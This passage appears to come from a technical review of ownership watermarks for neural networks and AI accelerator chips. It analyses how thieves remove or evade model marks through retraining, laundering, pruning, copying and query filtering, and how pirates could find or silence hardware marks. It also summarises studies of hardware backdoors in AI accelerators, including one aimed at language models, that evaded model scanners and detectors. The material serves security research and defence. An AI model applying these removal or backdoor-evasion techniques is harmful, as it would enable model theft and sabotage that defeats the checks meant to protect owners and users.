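The early commitment recommended in the previous section would stop a claimant from tuning the key model on the accused chip. The judge has to check that the commitment is older than the accused chip, not just the claimant's own chip. Even then, a claimant could prepare a key model on an existing chip and accuse its successor, if the successor rounds the same way. Möller and colleagues found no measurable difference between Nvidia's H100 and the older A100 for one operation in one of their models, so some rounding behaviour carries over between generations.

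A reference with the same design but no marking circuits would be a stronger safeguard. The only pair of processors on which the attack always failed, for one type of model, was an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100. The two gave bit-for-bit identical results on that model, so there was no difference to exploit.

However, the claimant provides the design for this reference, which is identical to the suspect chip only if the suspect is a copy. The judge should therefore first run the key model on both with many ordinary pictures and compare all the scores to the last digit. If the scores agree, apart from the rare cases in which a trigger fires by mistake, rounding can't explain a different answer on the key sample. If they often disagree, the suspect may be an unrelated design or use different software, and the wrong answer proves little.

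The judge can also look for the near tie between labels that the trick depends on. On the reference chip, the normal label should lead by far more than rounding could change. If the chip returns only labels, the judge can make many tiny changes to the key sample and see whether the label flips. In tests by Möller and colleagues, most prepared pictures stopped working after changes much smaller than one brightness step. The judge has to run this test on the reference chip because a real trigger circuit needs an exact match, so tiny changes would also stop it from firing on the suspect chip.

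More key samples would also help if they all had to use the same key model. The attack by Möller and colleagues succeeded more than half the time with up to four pictures per model, but was ineffective with larger sets. A claimant who is allowed to use a separate key model for each picture avoids this limit. That is a problem for current hardware marks, which each have only one key sample.

Finally, the judge could accept only well-known public models with unaltered weights as key models. Clements and Lao already used publicly available models in their experiments, so honest owners would lose little. But in earlier work, Möller and colleagues made models give different answers using only specially crafted inputs, although those differences came from software rather than chips. The judge would therefore still need to check for a near tie.

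## Can a thief remove or silence the mark in a stolen model?

A thief who has the model's file can remove most of the older marks. In one test, removal lowered accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Newer marks survive the attacks their designers tried, but the designers did not test against some threats. A thief who has only query access can train a copy, which usually lacks the mark unless the owner prepared for copying.

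As in the unremovability game, the thief succeeds only if the model stays useful and the removal costs less than training a new one.

### Retraining the weights

In 2018, Adi and colleagues tested their mark against a thief with as many training pictures and as much training time as the owner. The thief retrained either the last layer or all layers, in some tests after replacing the last layer's weights with random ones. Classifiers trained with the mark from the start matched about as many key-sample labels as before. When the owner had added the mark to a finished model, the harshest procedure erased much of it. An ImageNet classifier retrained on ImageNet still matched all 100 key-sample labels. After retraining for CIFAR-10, it matched 24, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 possible labels.

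Why did the mark last so well? Let $g(x_k)$ again be the chosen label's lead over the other labels on a key sample. A retraining step on a photograph $x$ with label $y$ changes this lead by about

$$\Delta g(x_k) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta g(x_k)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y)$$

The key sample stops working when the total of these changes exceeds its safety margin. But a finished model already labels its training photographs confidently, so the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and its gradient are close to zero. Photographs also have little in common with the abstract images used as key samples, so retraining on them doesn't push the key sample towards any particular label. The weights mostly drift, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Adi and colleagues retrained at the final learning rate of the original training, a hundredth of the initial rate, so their test was rather gentle.

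To remove the mark from a stolen model, Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, searched the model for patterns that push pictures into a particular class and used these as stand-ins for the key samples. The stand-ins didn't have to look like the real key samples. They then reset the neurons that responded mainly to the stand-ins and retrained the model.

Against the abstract-image mark, the thief had about 5,400 labelled photographs, or 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Matches fell from 100% to 7%, which is no better than an unmarked model. Accuracy fell from 91.85% to 84.73% when the owner had trained the mark in from the start, and from 91.55% to 88.25% when the owner had added it later. The early mark was no harder to erase, but erasing it lowered accuracy about twice as much. A word printed on the key samples was much easier to remove. With about 36 photographs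 per class, Aiken and colleagues cut matches from 100% to 1.4%, while accuracy fell from 90.24% to 87.65%.

### Which key samples last longest?

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using the 55 marked models described earlier. Their thief had half of the test photographs, plus pictures from another dataset, which the thief used the stolen model to label. The table shows the results for four of the marks on CIFAR-10, all of which started with 100% matches. An "informed" thief knows the owner's marking method but not the key samples, and generates imitations of them to retrain against. The last column shows the accuracy of a filter that tries to detect key samples, where guessing would give 50%.

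| Key samples | Matches after retraining (%) | After informed retraining (%) | After copying (%) | Filter accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 60 | 54 | 24 | 68 |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 99 | 17 | 95 | 50 |
| Photographs with a noise pattern | 99 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Ordinary photographs, wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 78 |

The formula above explains the last row. The thief's data contains similar photographs with correct labels, and retraining on them pushes the key samples back to their own correct labels. The noise pattern survived ordinary retraining because the thief's data had no examples that paired it with other labels. However, a thief who knew to look for a noise pattern could imitate it well enough to erase it. Knowing the method helped much less against abstract images, because imitating one memorised image reveals little about the others.

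Lee and colleagues conclude that all 11 marking methods are broken, but this depends on how many key samples must match to prove ownership. They count an attack as successful only if accuracy falls by no more than 5%. By that standard, uninformed retraining removed 19 of the 55 marks if the owner needs 10% of the key samples to match, and 36 if the owner needs 80%. The earlier calculation for random labels showed that 80% is far stricter than necessary. With ten labels, an unrelated model would practically never match 60 out of 100 key samples, and would match 24 only about once in 25,000 cases. The abstract-image mark on CIFAR-10 was damaged but still usable as evidence.

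The high numbers for unrelated pictures should be read with more caution, because all of these pictures have the same label. Aiken and colleagues found that an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier sometimes gave the chosen label to more than half of such pictures, depending on when they stopped training. Some of the 95% after copying may therefore not come from the mark.

### Bringing a faded mark back

Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, retrained models marked in five different ways, including the method of Adi and colleagues. They used 70% of the CIFAR-10 photographs to train the original models and the other 30% to retrain them as a thief would. All five marks lost matches, and none was consistently the best.

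They then trained the damaged models on the original photographs again, without any key samples, and some of the marks came back, with matches returning to 100% in the best cases. The original training had left the weights at a point where the loss was low for both the photographs and the key samples. If the thief's retraining moved the weights only a short distance, training on the original photographs could move them back towards that point. Recovery was best when the key samples were pictures of house numbers, which have nothing in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and worst when they were photographs with text on them.

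An owner could use this in a dispute, but the host would have to let the owner or a neutral expert retrain the suspect model. The judge should also have several unmarked models retrained the same way, to check that their matches don't rise too.

### Making the mark respond only to the exact key

Many removal methods rely on stand-ins for the key samples, so an owner can try to ensure that none exist. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on two kinds of altered photographs. Those with the exact trigger, a random 6-by-6-pixel patch, get the owner's label, while those with a slightly noisy version of the patch keep their correct label. The model therefore learns to ignore anything that only resembles the patch.

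To measure the effect, Qiu and colleagues add random noise to the key samples and record the standard deviation $\sigma$ at which they are about to stop working. Their training reduced $\sigma$ from 0.3569 to 0.0364. The patch consists of 108 numbers (36 pixels in three colours), and the volume of a ball in 108 dimensions grows with the 108th power of its radius. The space of patterns that could replace the key therefore shrank by a factor of

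$$\left(\frac{0.0364}{0.3569}\right)^{108} \approx 10^{-107}$$

They then tried three removal methods that reconstruct the trigger from the model. The table gives the average share of matches that remained on CIFAR-10. In the ISSBA mark, every key sample has its own faint pattern.

| Mark | Noise limit $\sigma$ | After Dehydra (%) | After MOTH (%) | After FeatureRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 0.066 | 15 | 76 | 97 |
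| ISSBA | 0.037 | 4 | 79 | 86 |
| Patch, ordinary training | 0.357 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Patch, SEW training | 0.036 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

The three attacks lowered the SEW model's accuracy from 92.8% to between 90.7% and 92.2%. Fine-tuning and pruning didn't remove the mark either, except at settings that ruined the classifier.

In the first row, Dehydra, a 2024 method for thieves with little data, left the abstract-image mark with 15 matches out of 100. An unrelated model reaches that many about once in 14 cases, so the matches are weak evidence of theft. Accuracy fell from 92.51% to 92.38%, a much smaller loss than the three to seven points from earlier laundering.

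SEW's narrow response, which Qiu and colleagues credit for its success, can't be the whole explanation. ISSBA has almost the same noise limit as SEW, and Dehydra still erased it. An older mark with a limit of 0.114, about three times SEW's, kept 89% of its matches after Dehydra. A low noise limit doesn't guarantee that an attacker will find nothing, because random noise tests all directions equally and an attacker searches for the few that work.

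### What a certificate promises

All these results concern particular attacks, and the next attack may be better. Ngo and colleagues describe two marks that come with a mathematical guarantee. In the scheme that Bansal and colleagues published in 2022, the owner trains the mark while adding random noise to the weights, so that it doesn't depend on their exact values. If $\theta$ stands for the marked model's weights and $\theta'$ for the thief's, the certificate covers every change with

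$$\|\theta'-\theta\|_2 \le r$$

The certificate holds however the thief arrived at the new weights, so it also covers methods nobody has invented yet. But the radius $r$ limits the combined change to all the weights. An 18-layer classifier has about 11 million weights, so a radius of 1 would allow an average change of only about 0.0003 per weight. In 2023, Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to other measures of distance, in which the largest individual changes count most. Under these measures, a thief can change every weight slightly and stay within the radius, so they suit fine-tuning better.

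Neither certificate covers a filter in front of an unchanged model. They also don't cover a copy trained on the model's answers, since the copy's weights are unrelated to the original's. A thief with the file can also retrain the model until its weights move beyond the certified radius. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, the mark by Bansal and colleagues faded during fine-tuning like the others. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only changes within the radius.

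### Pruning and compression

Pruning, which deletes weights or neurons that a network seems not to need, doesn't remove the mark first in most tests, even though the mark uses the network's spare capacity. Lee and colleagues deleted between 5% and 80% of the smallest weights, and only seven of the 55 marks fell below 80% matches while the model stayed accurate. However, they appear to have pruned only the fully connected layers, which hold a tiny share of the weights in the residual networks they used for CIFAR-10. In a stronger test, reported in *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned a classifier carrying their own mark. Its accuracy dropped sharply once they had deleted more than half of the weights, but the mark held until about 70%. Storing each weight with only four bits reduced accuracy by more than five points but didn't reduce matches.

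Huang and colleagues treat pruning as a game in which the owner marks the model first and the thief then decides how much to delete. Let $k$ be the share of neurons that the thief deletes, $\rho$ the share that carries the mark, $\gamma$ the share of trigger pictures in the training data, and $\eta$ a measure of how well the thief can find the right neurons. If the share of matches was $W_0$ before the attack, they assume that afterwards it is at most

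$$W_0\,e^{-ak}+\varepsilon_{\text{res}}, \qquad a=\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{res}}$ is a remainder that the thief can't remove. Deleting neurons also reduces accuracy at a rate $\alpha$ and takes effort at a rate $c$. If $\beta$ says how much the thief cares about removing the mark, the best choice is

$$k^*=\frac1a\,\ln\frac{\beta W_0 a}{\alpha+c}$$

If $a=100$, $\beta=1$, $W_0=0.9$ and $\alpha+c=2$, the thief deletes 3.8% of the neurons, and the exponential term falls from 90% to 2%. Substituting $k^*$ into that term gives $(\alpha+c)/(\beta a)$, which doesn't depend on $W_0$, so a higher initial match rate doesn't help the owner as long as pruning is worthwhile at all.

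The formula is an upper bound on the surviving mark, although the abstract presents it as a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that any of the mark will survive. It also implies that sparse marks are easier to remove, since a smaller $\rho$ makes $a$ larger. The abstract says that sparse marks resist removal, yet Huang and colleagues advise owners to spread the mark over more neurons. The role of $\gamma$ is also odd, because more trigger pictures in the training data make the mark easier to delete.

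### Training a copy on the model's answers

If a thief trains a copy on the model's answers but never queries it with the abstract trigger images, the copy can't learn the owner's chosen labels for them directly. Any matches with those labels must come from faint side effects of the mark on the model's answers to ordinary pictures. Probabilities for all labels reveal more of these side effects than the top label alone.

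Ngo and colleagues copied marked 18-layer classifiers by running the classifiers' own training photographs through them and training new models on only the winning labels. When the mark had been embedded with the training method of Adi and colleagues, 18% of the matches between key samples and their assigned labels survived in the copy if the keys were unrelated pictures, and none survived if the keys carried a noise pattern. Retraining the copy on the original photographs didn't restore the mark, because the copy's weights had never been close to the original's.

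The owner can prepare for copying with T2S, short for "tuning to survive". During training, the owner keeps a practice copy with weights $\theta_S$, which learns from the answers of the marked model with weights $\theta_T$:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}(\theta_S,\theta_T)$$

The owner then tests the practice copy on the key samples. Because $\theta_S'$ depends on $\theta_T$, the chain rule shows how to change the *original* so that the copy will match more of them:

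$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}}{\partial \theta_T}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}}{\partial \theta_S'}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T}$$

A second term in the training objective keeps the original accurate on photographs. The table shows what happened when the thief sent 50,000 queries and received only the winning labels. The comparison is with a conventional mark that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018.

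| Dataset | Original's accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) | Matches, conventional mark (%) | Matches, T2S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 0 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 0 | 68.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.0 | 36.4 | 0 | 90.4 |

The accuracy figures are for T2S-marked models and their copies. When the thief received probabilities instead, the copies matched 94% to 99.9% of the key samples. Copying the copy didn't help the thief either. Unmarked models matched at most 0.3% of the key samples on average, so the high rates aren't due to chance.

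The key samples in these tests taught the model a rule rather than a set of memorised images. For CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues added one pattern to 500 pictures of trucks and trained the model to call them frogs. A copy can learn such a rule more easily than 100 unrelated facts, but as with any pattern mark, the formula for random labels doesn't apply. Even so, the mark's survival depended mostly on the practice copy. Without it, only 4% of the CIFAR-10 matches survived, even when the thief received probabilities.

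The mark was weaker when the copy also learned from correct labels. Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the marked model's probabilities and the true labels of the CIFAR-10 training set. This copy was 90.2% accurate and matched 74% of the key samples on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A thief who can label some pictures independently is therefore harder to catch.

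Results for copying also vary a lot between studies, so one good result for a mark is weak evidence that it will survive elsewhere. EWE, a mark designed to survive copying, kept 65% to 69% of its matches for three of the four trigger types in tests by Ngo and colleagues. It kept 0.6% in tests by Mei and colleagues. Both groups copied an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier using only the labels it gave to training photographs, so the difference must come from details such as the choice of key samples and the training settings.

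### Filtering and altering queries

The thief can also leave the weights alone and try to recognise the key samples that the owner sends as test queries. Lee and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct ordinary photographs, then flagged any picture that the networks reconstructed badly. They set the filter to flag at most one in 1,000 of its training photographs. The thief's service then returns a random label for each flagged picture, which would hardly affect ordinary users if their pictures are flagged at a similar rate. For 38 of the 55 marked models, the filter was right at least 85% of the time on an equal mix of key samples and ordinary pictures.

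How good does the filter have to be? Suppose that it catches a share $c$ of 100 key samples and that the classifier has ten labels. The caught ones still match by chance one time in ten, so the owner can expect

$$100\,(1-c)+10\,c$$

matches. An owner who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false match needs 21, so the thief has to catch about 88 of the 100. For abstract images on CIFAR-10, the filter's accuracy of 67.5% means that it caught only about 35, assuming that it flagged almost no ordinary pictures. The owner would still get about 68 matches. On handwritten digits, where abstract images stand out much more, the filter was 99.5% accurate and would have hidden the mark.

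In *BlockDoor*, Puah, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built separate filters for different kinds of key sample and assumed the thief had a third of the training data. Before filtering, every marked model matched on 100% of its key samples.

| Key samples | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with filter (%) | Matches with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs altered to fool the model | 84.9 | 84.8 | 12 |
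| Pictures from another dataset, familiar to the filter | 85.9 | 79.8 | 12 |
| Pictures from another dataset, new to the filter | 85.9 | 77.9 | 83 |
| Photographs with random labels | 85.3 | 64.5 | 2 |

The abstract of this work-in-progress paper gives a reduction in matches of up to 98% and an accuracy loss of under 1%, but these figures come from different rows. In the test with the 98% reduction, accuracy fell by 21 points to 64.5%. Puah and colleagues used a weaker classifier to check the labels in that test, and a thief with a third of the training data could probably train a classifier with better accuracy than 64.5%. The third row is the most relevant to abstract images, since a thief doesn't know where the owner's key samples came from. In that row, the filter hid only 17% of them.

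A thief could also add noise to every picture to disrupt a mark that reacts only to an exact patch. Qiu and colleagues tried this on SEW. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut the matches from 100% to 15%, but it also cut accuracy from 93% to 63%, so they conclude that noise isn't a practical attack. However, a thief could use a filter to find suspicious pictures and add noise only to those. Most users would notice nothing, so an owner who relies on SEW should also test this combination.

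### Is stealing still cheaper than training?

Qiu and colleagues leave copying out of their tests because a thief with enough pictures and computing power would rather build a new model. The T2S experiments partly support this. For CIFAR-10, the thief's 50,000 queries came from the owner's training photographs. A network trained on these photographs with their true labels reached 90% accuracy, while the copies reached 82% with label-only answers and 87% with probabilities, so a thief who already had the labels would have done better to train on them. But labels are often the expensive part, and the thief doesn't need the owner's photographs. Queries from another image collection, STL-10, produced a copy with 88% accuracy, though it also matched every key sample.

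Removal looks much more worthwhile for a thief who has the file. The security proof by Adi and colleagues assumes persistency, meaning that starting from the stolen model saves the thief no time. Dehydra makes this doubtful for their own mark. A direct test would be to run Dehydra on a network with random weights, using the same data and computing time, and see whether the network gets anywhere near 92%. That seems very unlikely, because Dehydra is meant for thieves with little data.

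The classifiers in these tests are also cheap to replace. At the speed Qiu and colleagues report, training a marked CIFAR-10 classifier takes about two hours. Puah and colleagues put the cost of training a model with more than a billion weights at over a million dollars. A thief with such a model could spend far more on removing the mark than any of these experiments did and still save money. The thief might also accept losing a few points of accuracy, or recover them with further training.

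## Can a pirate find or disable the mark in a copied chip?

A pirate who has an editable copy of the design can probably find the mark and remove it without reducing the network's accuracy. A pirate who has only finished chips can't remove it, but can probably stop it from responding. Both judgements are inferred from how the added circuits work, because nobody seems to have published an attack on this kind of mark.

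### What the pirate can edit

Clements and Lao argue that hardware marks naturally resist removal because circuits don't change after manufacture. This is true of surplus chips from a foundry, but a pirate who steals a design can edit it before making any chips. The same paper describes supply chains that give adversaries access to low-level designs.

A pirate who has found the mark can disable it with a simple edit. In the earlier example, an XOR gate turns 22 into 54 whenever the trigger's signal is 1. If the pirate fixes that signal at 0, the block multiplies correctly for every input. This makes the chip slightly more accurate, whereas removing a mark from a neural network usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

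The design for an FPGA is a configuration file, so a pirate may be able to change it even after the product is in use. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers typically encrypt this file, and cites a 2019 study in which Kataria and colleagues defeated a Cisco security module by manipulating its FPGA configuration directly. *A Look at the Dark Side of Hardware Reverse Engineering* strengthens an existing watermarking scheme for FPGA designs with opaque predicates, which are pieces of logic whose output is constant but looks variable. It then presents methods that find and alter the strengthened marks automatically. Those marks work differently from *DeepHardMark*, so the result shows only that a pirate can automate this kind of attack.

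A pirate who has only the layout must first recover the gates and connections, then work out which of them form each functional block. This takes effort, but a foundry that steals designs has the skills and files to do it.

Clements and Lao also assume that the pirate lacks the behavioural description of the design. They took this assumption from older work on marking circuits, where it is more reasonable because outsiders may not know what a control circuit should do in every state. A multiplier's correct behaviour, however, is common knowledge, and in their 2024 follow-up Clements and Lao describe an accelerator's blocks as computing well-understood mathematical operations.

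None of their three papers on hardware marks reports an attempt to find or remove one. They call their marks challenging to detect, but they base this on the small size of the circuits and on other researchers' difficulty in detecting Trojans.

### How to look for added circuits

The most direct method is to use equivalence-checking software to compare each block with a correct version. The pirate can write the correct version in a single line that sets the output to the product of the two inputs. The inputs for which the software reports a mismatch are the trigger pattern.

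A pirate can also compare the blocks with one another. In an array of 1,024 multipliers, every block should compute the same function, so one that deviates stands out. The designer could hide the difference by adding the same circuits to every block, which would take up to a thousand times as much extra circuitry, but comparing the blocks with true multiplication would still expose the added circuits.

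If the trigger compares few bits, the pirate can find it without the design by trying every input. In a 32-by-32 array of 8-bit multipliers with one row active at a time, trying all 65,536 pairs of inputs on every multiplier takes about 2.1 million clock cycles, or 21 milliseconds at 100 million cycles per second, plus the time to load the numbers and read the results.

Random simulation is easier to set up but less thorough. The tester feeds random inputs to the circuit and looks for wrong results. A trigger that compares $b$ bits fires on a random input with probability $2^{-b}$, so a designer can defeat this test by making the trigger compare more bits.

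However, a wider trigger is easier to find with software that searches for wires that almost never influence the output. One such program is FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), which Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) assessed in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit*. In a trigger that compares $b$ bits, changing one bit affects the result only if all the others match, which happens in a fraction $2^{-(b-1)}$ of cases. The table shows how reducing one of the designer's two problems makes the other worse.

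| Bits compared | Chance that 100,000 random inputs fire the trigger | Time to try every input on one block, at 100 million per second | Share of cases in which a given bit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78% | 0.7 milliseconds | 1 in 33,000 |
| 32 | 1 in 43,000 | 43 seconds | 1 in 2 billion |
| 48 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 33 days | 1 in 140 trillion |
| 64 | 1 in 180 trillion | 5,800 years | 1 in 9 quintillion |

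Ordinary circuits also contain rarely active logic, for example to handle overflows, so the pirate would get false alarms. But the pirate could check each flagged part against the correct arithmetic.

Real networks are often better test inputs than random numbers. *DeepHardMark*'s triggers fired by mistake in 0.14% to 0.78% of evaluations, so a pirate who compared each result with the correct one would find a wrong result within a few hundred evaluations on average. The later, signature-aligned marks fire by mistake much less often, but a trigger that fires once in 4.6 million operations would still fire about 20 times in a hundred million.

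Learned detectors need neither a reference nor an input that fires the trigger. GNN4TJ, for example, turns a circuit description into a graph of data flows and classifies the graph as clean or suspicious. According to *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), it has learned to recognise counters, comparisons with constants and XOR gates on outputs. *DeepHardMark*'s triggers compare inputs with constants, and its payloads are XOR gates on outputs, so GNN4TJ might recognise the mark. However, a pirate who has only the gates would first have to reconstruct a higher-level description of the circuit.

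Measuring a chip's power consumption is less useful to a pirate. These tests usually compare a chip with a clean one, and every chip the pirate has contains the mark.

### What recent backdoor studies found

Three studies since October 2025 put malicious circuits into accelerators and reported that existing checks missed them. Their evidence that checks fail is strongest for software that examines models and weakest for tests of the circuits themselves.

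In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain and colleagues split a backdoor between a slightly altered image classifier and the chip, so that neither part misbehaves alone. Two scanners for tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, caught none of the altered classifiers. Two detectors of triggered inputs did no better than guessing, although they worked well on a conventional backdoor.

Amgain and colleagues also describe the circuits as undetectable, but they didn't run any hardware tests. They judged it impractical to find the circuits by testing the chip with many inputs or by measuring physical side effects such as power use. Their evidence is the size of the circuits, which added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power. Co-author Swarup Bhunia is more optimistic about detection in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. Bhunia thinks an effective defence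 could check the manufactured silicon for malicious circuits, however small, and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) targeted FINN, a program that turns trained networks into FPGA accelerators. FINN checks an accelerator by running a single input and comparing the output with the expected result. It resets the design for each check, so a circuit that activates only after a certain number of images will always pass. But this is a very weak check. In the most damaging version, the circuit activated at the fifth image and cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, so anyone who tried a few dozen images on the board would have noticed. An attacker could choose a later start, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't run a dedicated Trojan detector.

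According to a research summary on Grantome, a digital backdoor can respond only to the passage of time or to particular data. The *FINN-Tro* circuit responds to time, while an ownership mark responds to data. FINN's check would almost certainly also miss an ownership mark, because the test input is unlikely to be the key sample. Ahmed and colleagues leave input-triggered backdoors to future work.

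The November 2026 study by Amgain, Paria and colleagues extends the *HAMLOCK* approach to language models. The backdoor never activated in 50,000 to 100,000 random simulations. By the rule of three from the section on fidelity, the activation rate is therefore at most 3 to 6 in 100,000 random inputs, depending on the number of simulations. A 32-bit exact-match trigger would nearly always pass the same test, so this finding carries over to ownership marks, but it doesn't show how well the stronger methods above would work.

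Amgain and colleagues report that the circuit added only 4 lookup tables to a design with about 233,000, and 0.07% to its estimated power. Four tables are probably too few for the circuit alone, because it has to compare at least one pair of 32-bit numbers and four six-input tables have only 24 inputs in total. The design software may have saved some logic elsewhere, and they acknowledge that its results vary slightly between runs.

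They report no scores for learned detectors or for searches for rarely active logic. Instead, they argue that the individual signals in their circuit change often and that the circuit lacks the patterns GNN4TJ learned. Neither argument applies to an exact-match trigger, which is rarely active and contains those patterns.

The success against model scanners also doesn't show that a pirate would miss the mark in a chip. An accelerator's owner leaves the key model unaltered, so a scanner would find nothing in it. The defenders in these studies also mostly examined the model or the finished system, while a pirate with the design can examine every gate.

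### Silencing the mark without finding it

Someone running a copied chip could also disable the mark without knowing where it is or whether it exists. No published experiment tests this, so the following is an analysis of the exact-match triggers that Clements and Lao describe.

Suppose a mark has $k$ triggers and the host changes something that leaves the bits at each trigger intact with probability $q$. If the triggers are affected independently, all of them fire with probability

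$$P(\text{all fire}) = q^k$$

If each of 18 triggers independently survives a disturbance with probability $q = 0.9$, all of them survive only 15% of the time. The search for the mark discarded unnecessary changes, so losing even one trigger may restore the key model's normal answer. A mark with two triggers would survive the same disturbance 81% of the time, which is another advantage of the smaller, signature-aligned marks.

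A pirate can try to disable the mark by changing the number format. An accelerator for whole numbers stores each value as a whole number of steps, so 0.33 becomes 11 with a step of 0.03 but 10 with a step of 0.032. A trigger that fires on 2 and 11 then receives 2 and 10, and doesn't fire. The new step size may also change a few of the customers' answers.

With floating-point numbers, the host can avoid even that. Doubling the input of a ReLU block simply doubles its output:

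$$\text{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$$

The host can double the weights and constants in one layer and halve the weights in the next. Doubling a floating-point number normally changes only its exponent, so the final scores stay the same to the last bit. But every nonzero number that enters the ReLU blocks between the two layers now has a different bit pattern, so triggers built to match the old patterns don't fire.

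The host's software can move operations to different blocks by shuffling the neurons in a layer before it loads a customer's network. The order of the neurons is arbitrary as long as the next layer uses the same order, and whole-number results don't change unless an intermediate total overflows. If one block in 1,024 is marked and the shuffle is thorough, an operation meant for that block would reach it only about once in 1,024 attempts.

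The host could also swap the two inputs of every multiplication, if the array allows it. The product of 11 and 2 is still 22, but the trigger needs 2 on the first input and 11 on the second. This resembles a defence against sabotage, which a pirate can also use against the owner. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* describes an approach that combines design analysis with ways of silencing triggers while the chip runs, such as scrambling the data before it reaches a suspect component.

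The host could change the inputs slightly, for example by making every picture one brightness step lighter. This would change many of the numbers in the first layers and probably stop triggers there from firing. It is the easiest method, but customers who compare their results with another chip's might notice small differences.

A host can prevent the test by offering only its own models, but it would lose customers who want to run their own networks. Clements and Lao expect most applications to need custom networks, because networks work best when tuned for the task. A host could compromise by accepting only well-known public models, but an owner who used one of those as the key model could still run the test.

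A designer could respond by making triggers less sensitive to format, for instance by ignoring the exponent, or by placing them in many blocks. Either change would cause more mistakes in customers' networks. An owner can also look for signs of interference by running ordinary networks and comparing their scores with those from an exact simulation. This comparison would reveal a new step size or altered pictures, but might miss shuffled neurons and doubled weights.

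Physical access is probably the better answer, because all these methods leave the added gates in the chip. If a court gives the owner's expert the chip, the expert can load the key model with the original software or inspect the places where the gates should be. But silencing defeats the remote test, so the owner may struggle to collect enough evidence to persuade a court to grant that access.

### Is it a mark or a backdoor?

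An honest buyer who scans a marked chip for sabotage may find an unexplained circuit that gives the wrong result for 2 times 11, but can't tell from the circuit alone why someone put it there. *DeepHardMark* uses the same kind of trigger and payload as the attack that Clements and Lao published in 2018, so a detector may well find both or miss both.

Saboteurs can disguise their work as ownership marks if buyers learn to ignore such circuits as probable watermarks, but designers can't sell marked chips if buyers reject every chip that has one. Other protective circuits raise similar concerns. Logic locking, for example, makes a chip work properly only with the right key, and *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning* (2023) shows how attackers can use this protection against neural networks.

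Even if the designer discloses that the chip has a mark, the buyer needs some way to check, because a saboteur can make the same claim. Publishing the trigger patterns would let any buyer confirm that the blocks work correctly on all other inputs, but any pirate could then find the mark too.

A trusted laboratory could hold the secret instead. The designer would give it the design files, the trigger patterns, the key model and the key samples. The laboratory would exclude the disclosed patterns, run the equivalence check on everything else, and tell buyers how many patterns there are and that it found no other deviation. Clements and Lao don't propose this. It would depend on the laboratory's staff keeping the secret and would cover only the design files. A foundry could still add a malicious circuit during manufacture, so somebody would also have to check the silicon.

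A simpler version uses only a cryptographic commitment to the patterns, which the designer publishes before selling the chip. If a buyer later finds a suspicious circuit, the designer can open the commitment and show that the circuit belongs to the mark. This helps settle a dispute, but the buyer can't use it to check in advance whether the chip is safe.

A disclosed mark can still do harm, because someone who knows the patterns could try to craft a picture that sets off the triggers in a customer's network and changes the answer. The laboratory could test for this by keeping the circuits fixed and searching for such pictures. Attackers can already fool most image classifiers with small changes to a picture, so the laboratory should run the same search on an unmarked chip and count only the difference as danger added by the mark.

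Bhunia recommends run-time monitoring, which could protect a buyer whatever the circuit's purpose. The evidence so far is mixed. Amgain, Paria and colleagues tested BEAT, a program that looks for signs of a backdoor in a language model's replies. On the compromised system, BEAT caught 93% to 97% of triggered inputs in the easiest setting, but only 5% to 12% in a harder one.

### Harmless marks

A mark would be much easier to accept if someone who knew the key could do no damage with it. Several of the model marks described earlier come close. *R-CoT* makes a language model write unnecessary checks but is meant to leave its final answer correct. GuardVLA never changes a robot's movements, and Le Merrer and colleagues' method teaches a classifier the right labels for altered pictures.

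A designer has fewer options when the mark is in a chip's arithmetic. Clements and Lao's definition allows the answer chosen for a key sample to be the correct one, which makes the demonstration harmless, but the marked block still multiplies incorrectly. In another customer's network, the same error could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A smaller payload looks more promising, though nobody seems to have tried one. The circuit could flip only the lowest bit, turning 22 into 23 instead of 54. An error of 1 in a product that can reach 65,025 would rarely change a label, and someone who knew the trigger could do little with it. To detect the mark, the owner would have to compare the chip's scores with a simulation, as suggested earlier, but ordinary rounding could hide such a small deviation.

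The layout marks, register choices and test modes described earlier do not change the chip's normal results, but they are hard to check remotely. Even a test mode helps only if the host lets customers switch it on.

*SIGNED* (2020), which applies to digital circuits in general, samples sensitive parts of the design to form a signature that reflects both the circuit's function and its structure. The owner reads this signature by sending challenges and checking the responses. Tampering can change the responses, so the same test is also meant to reveal Trojans. A buyer could therefore see such a mark as a reason to trust the chip, but would need an explanation for a *DeepHardMark* circuit.
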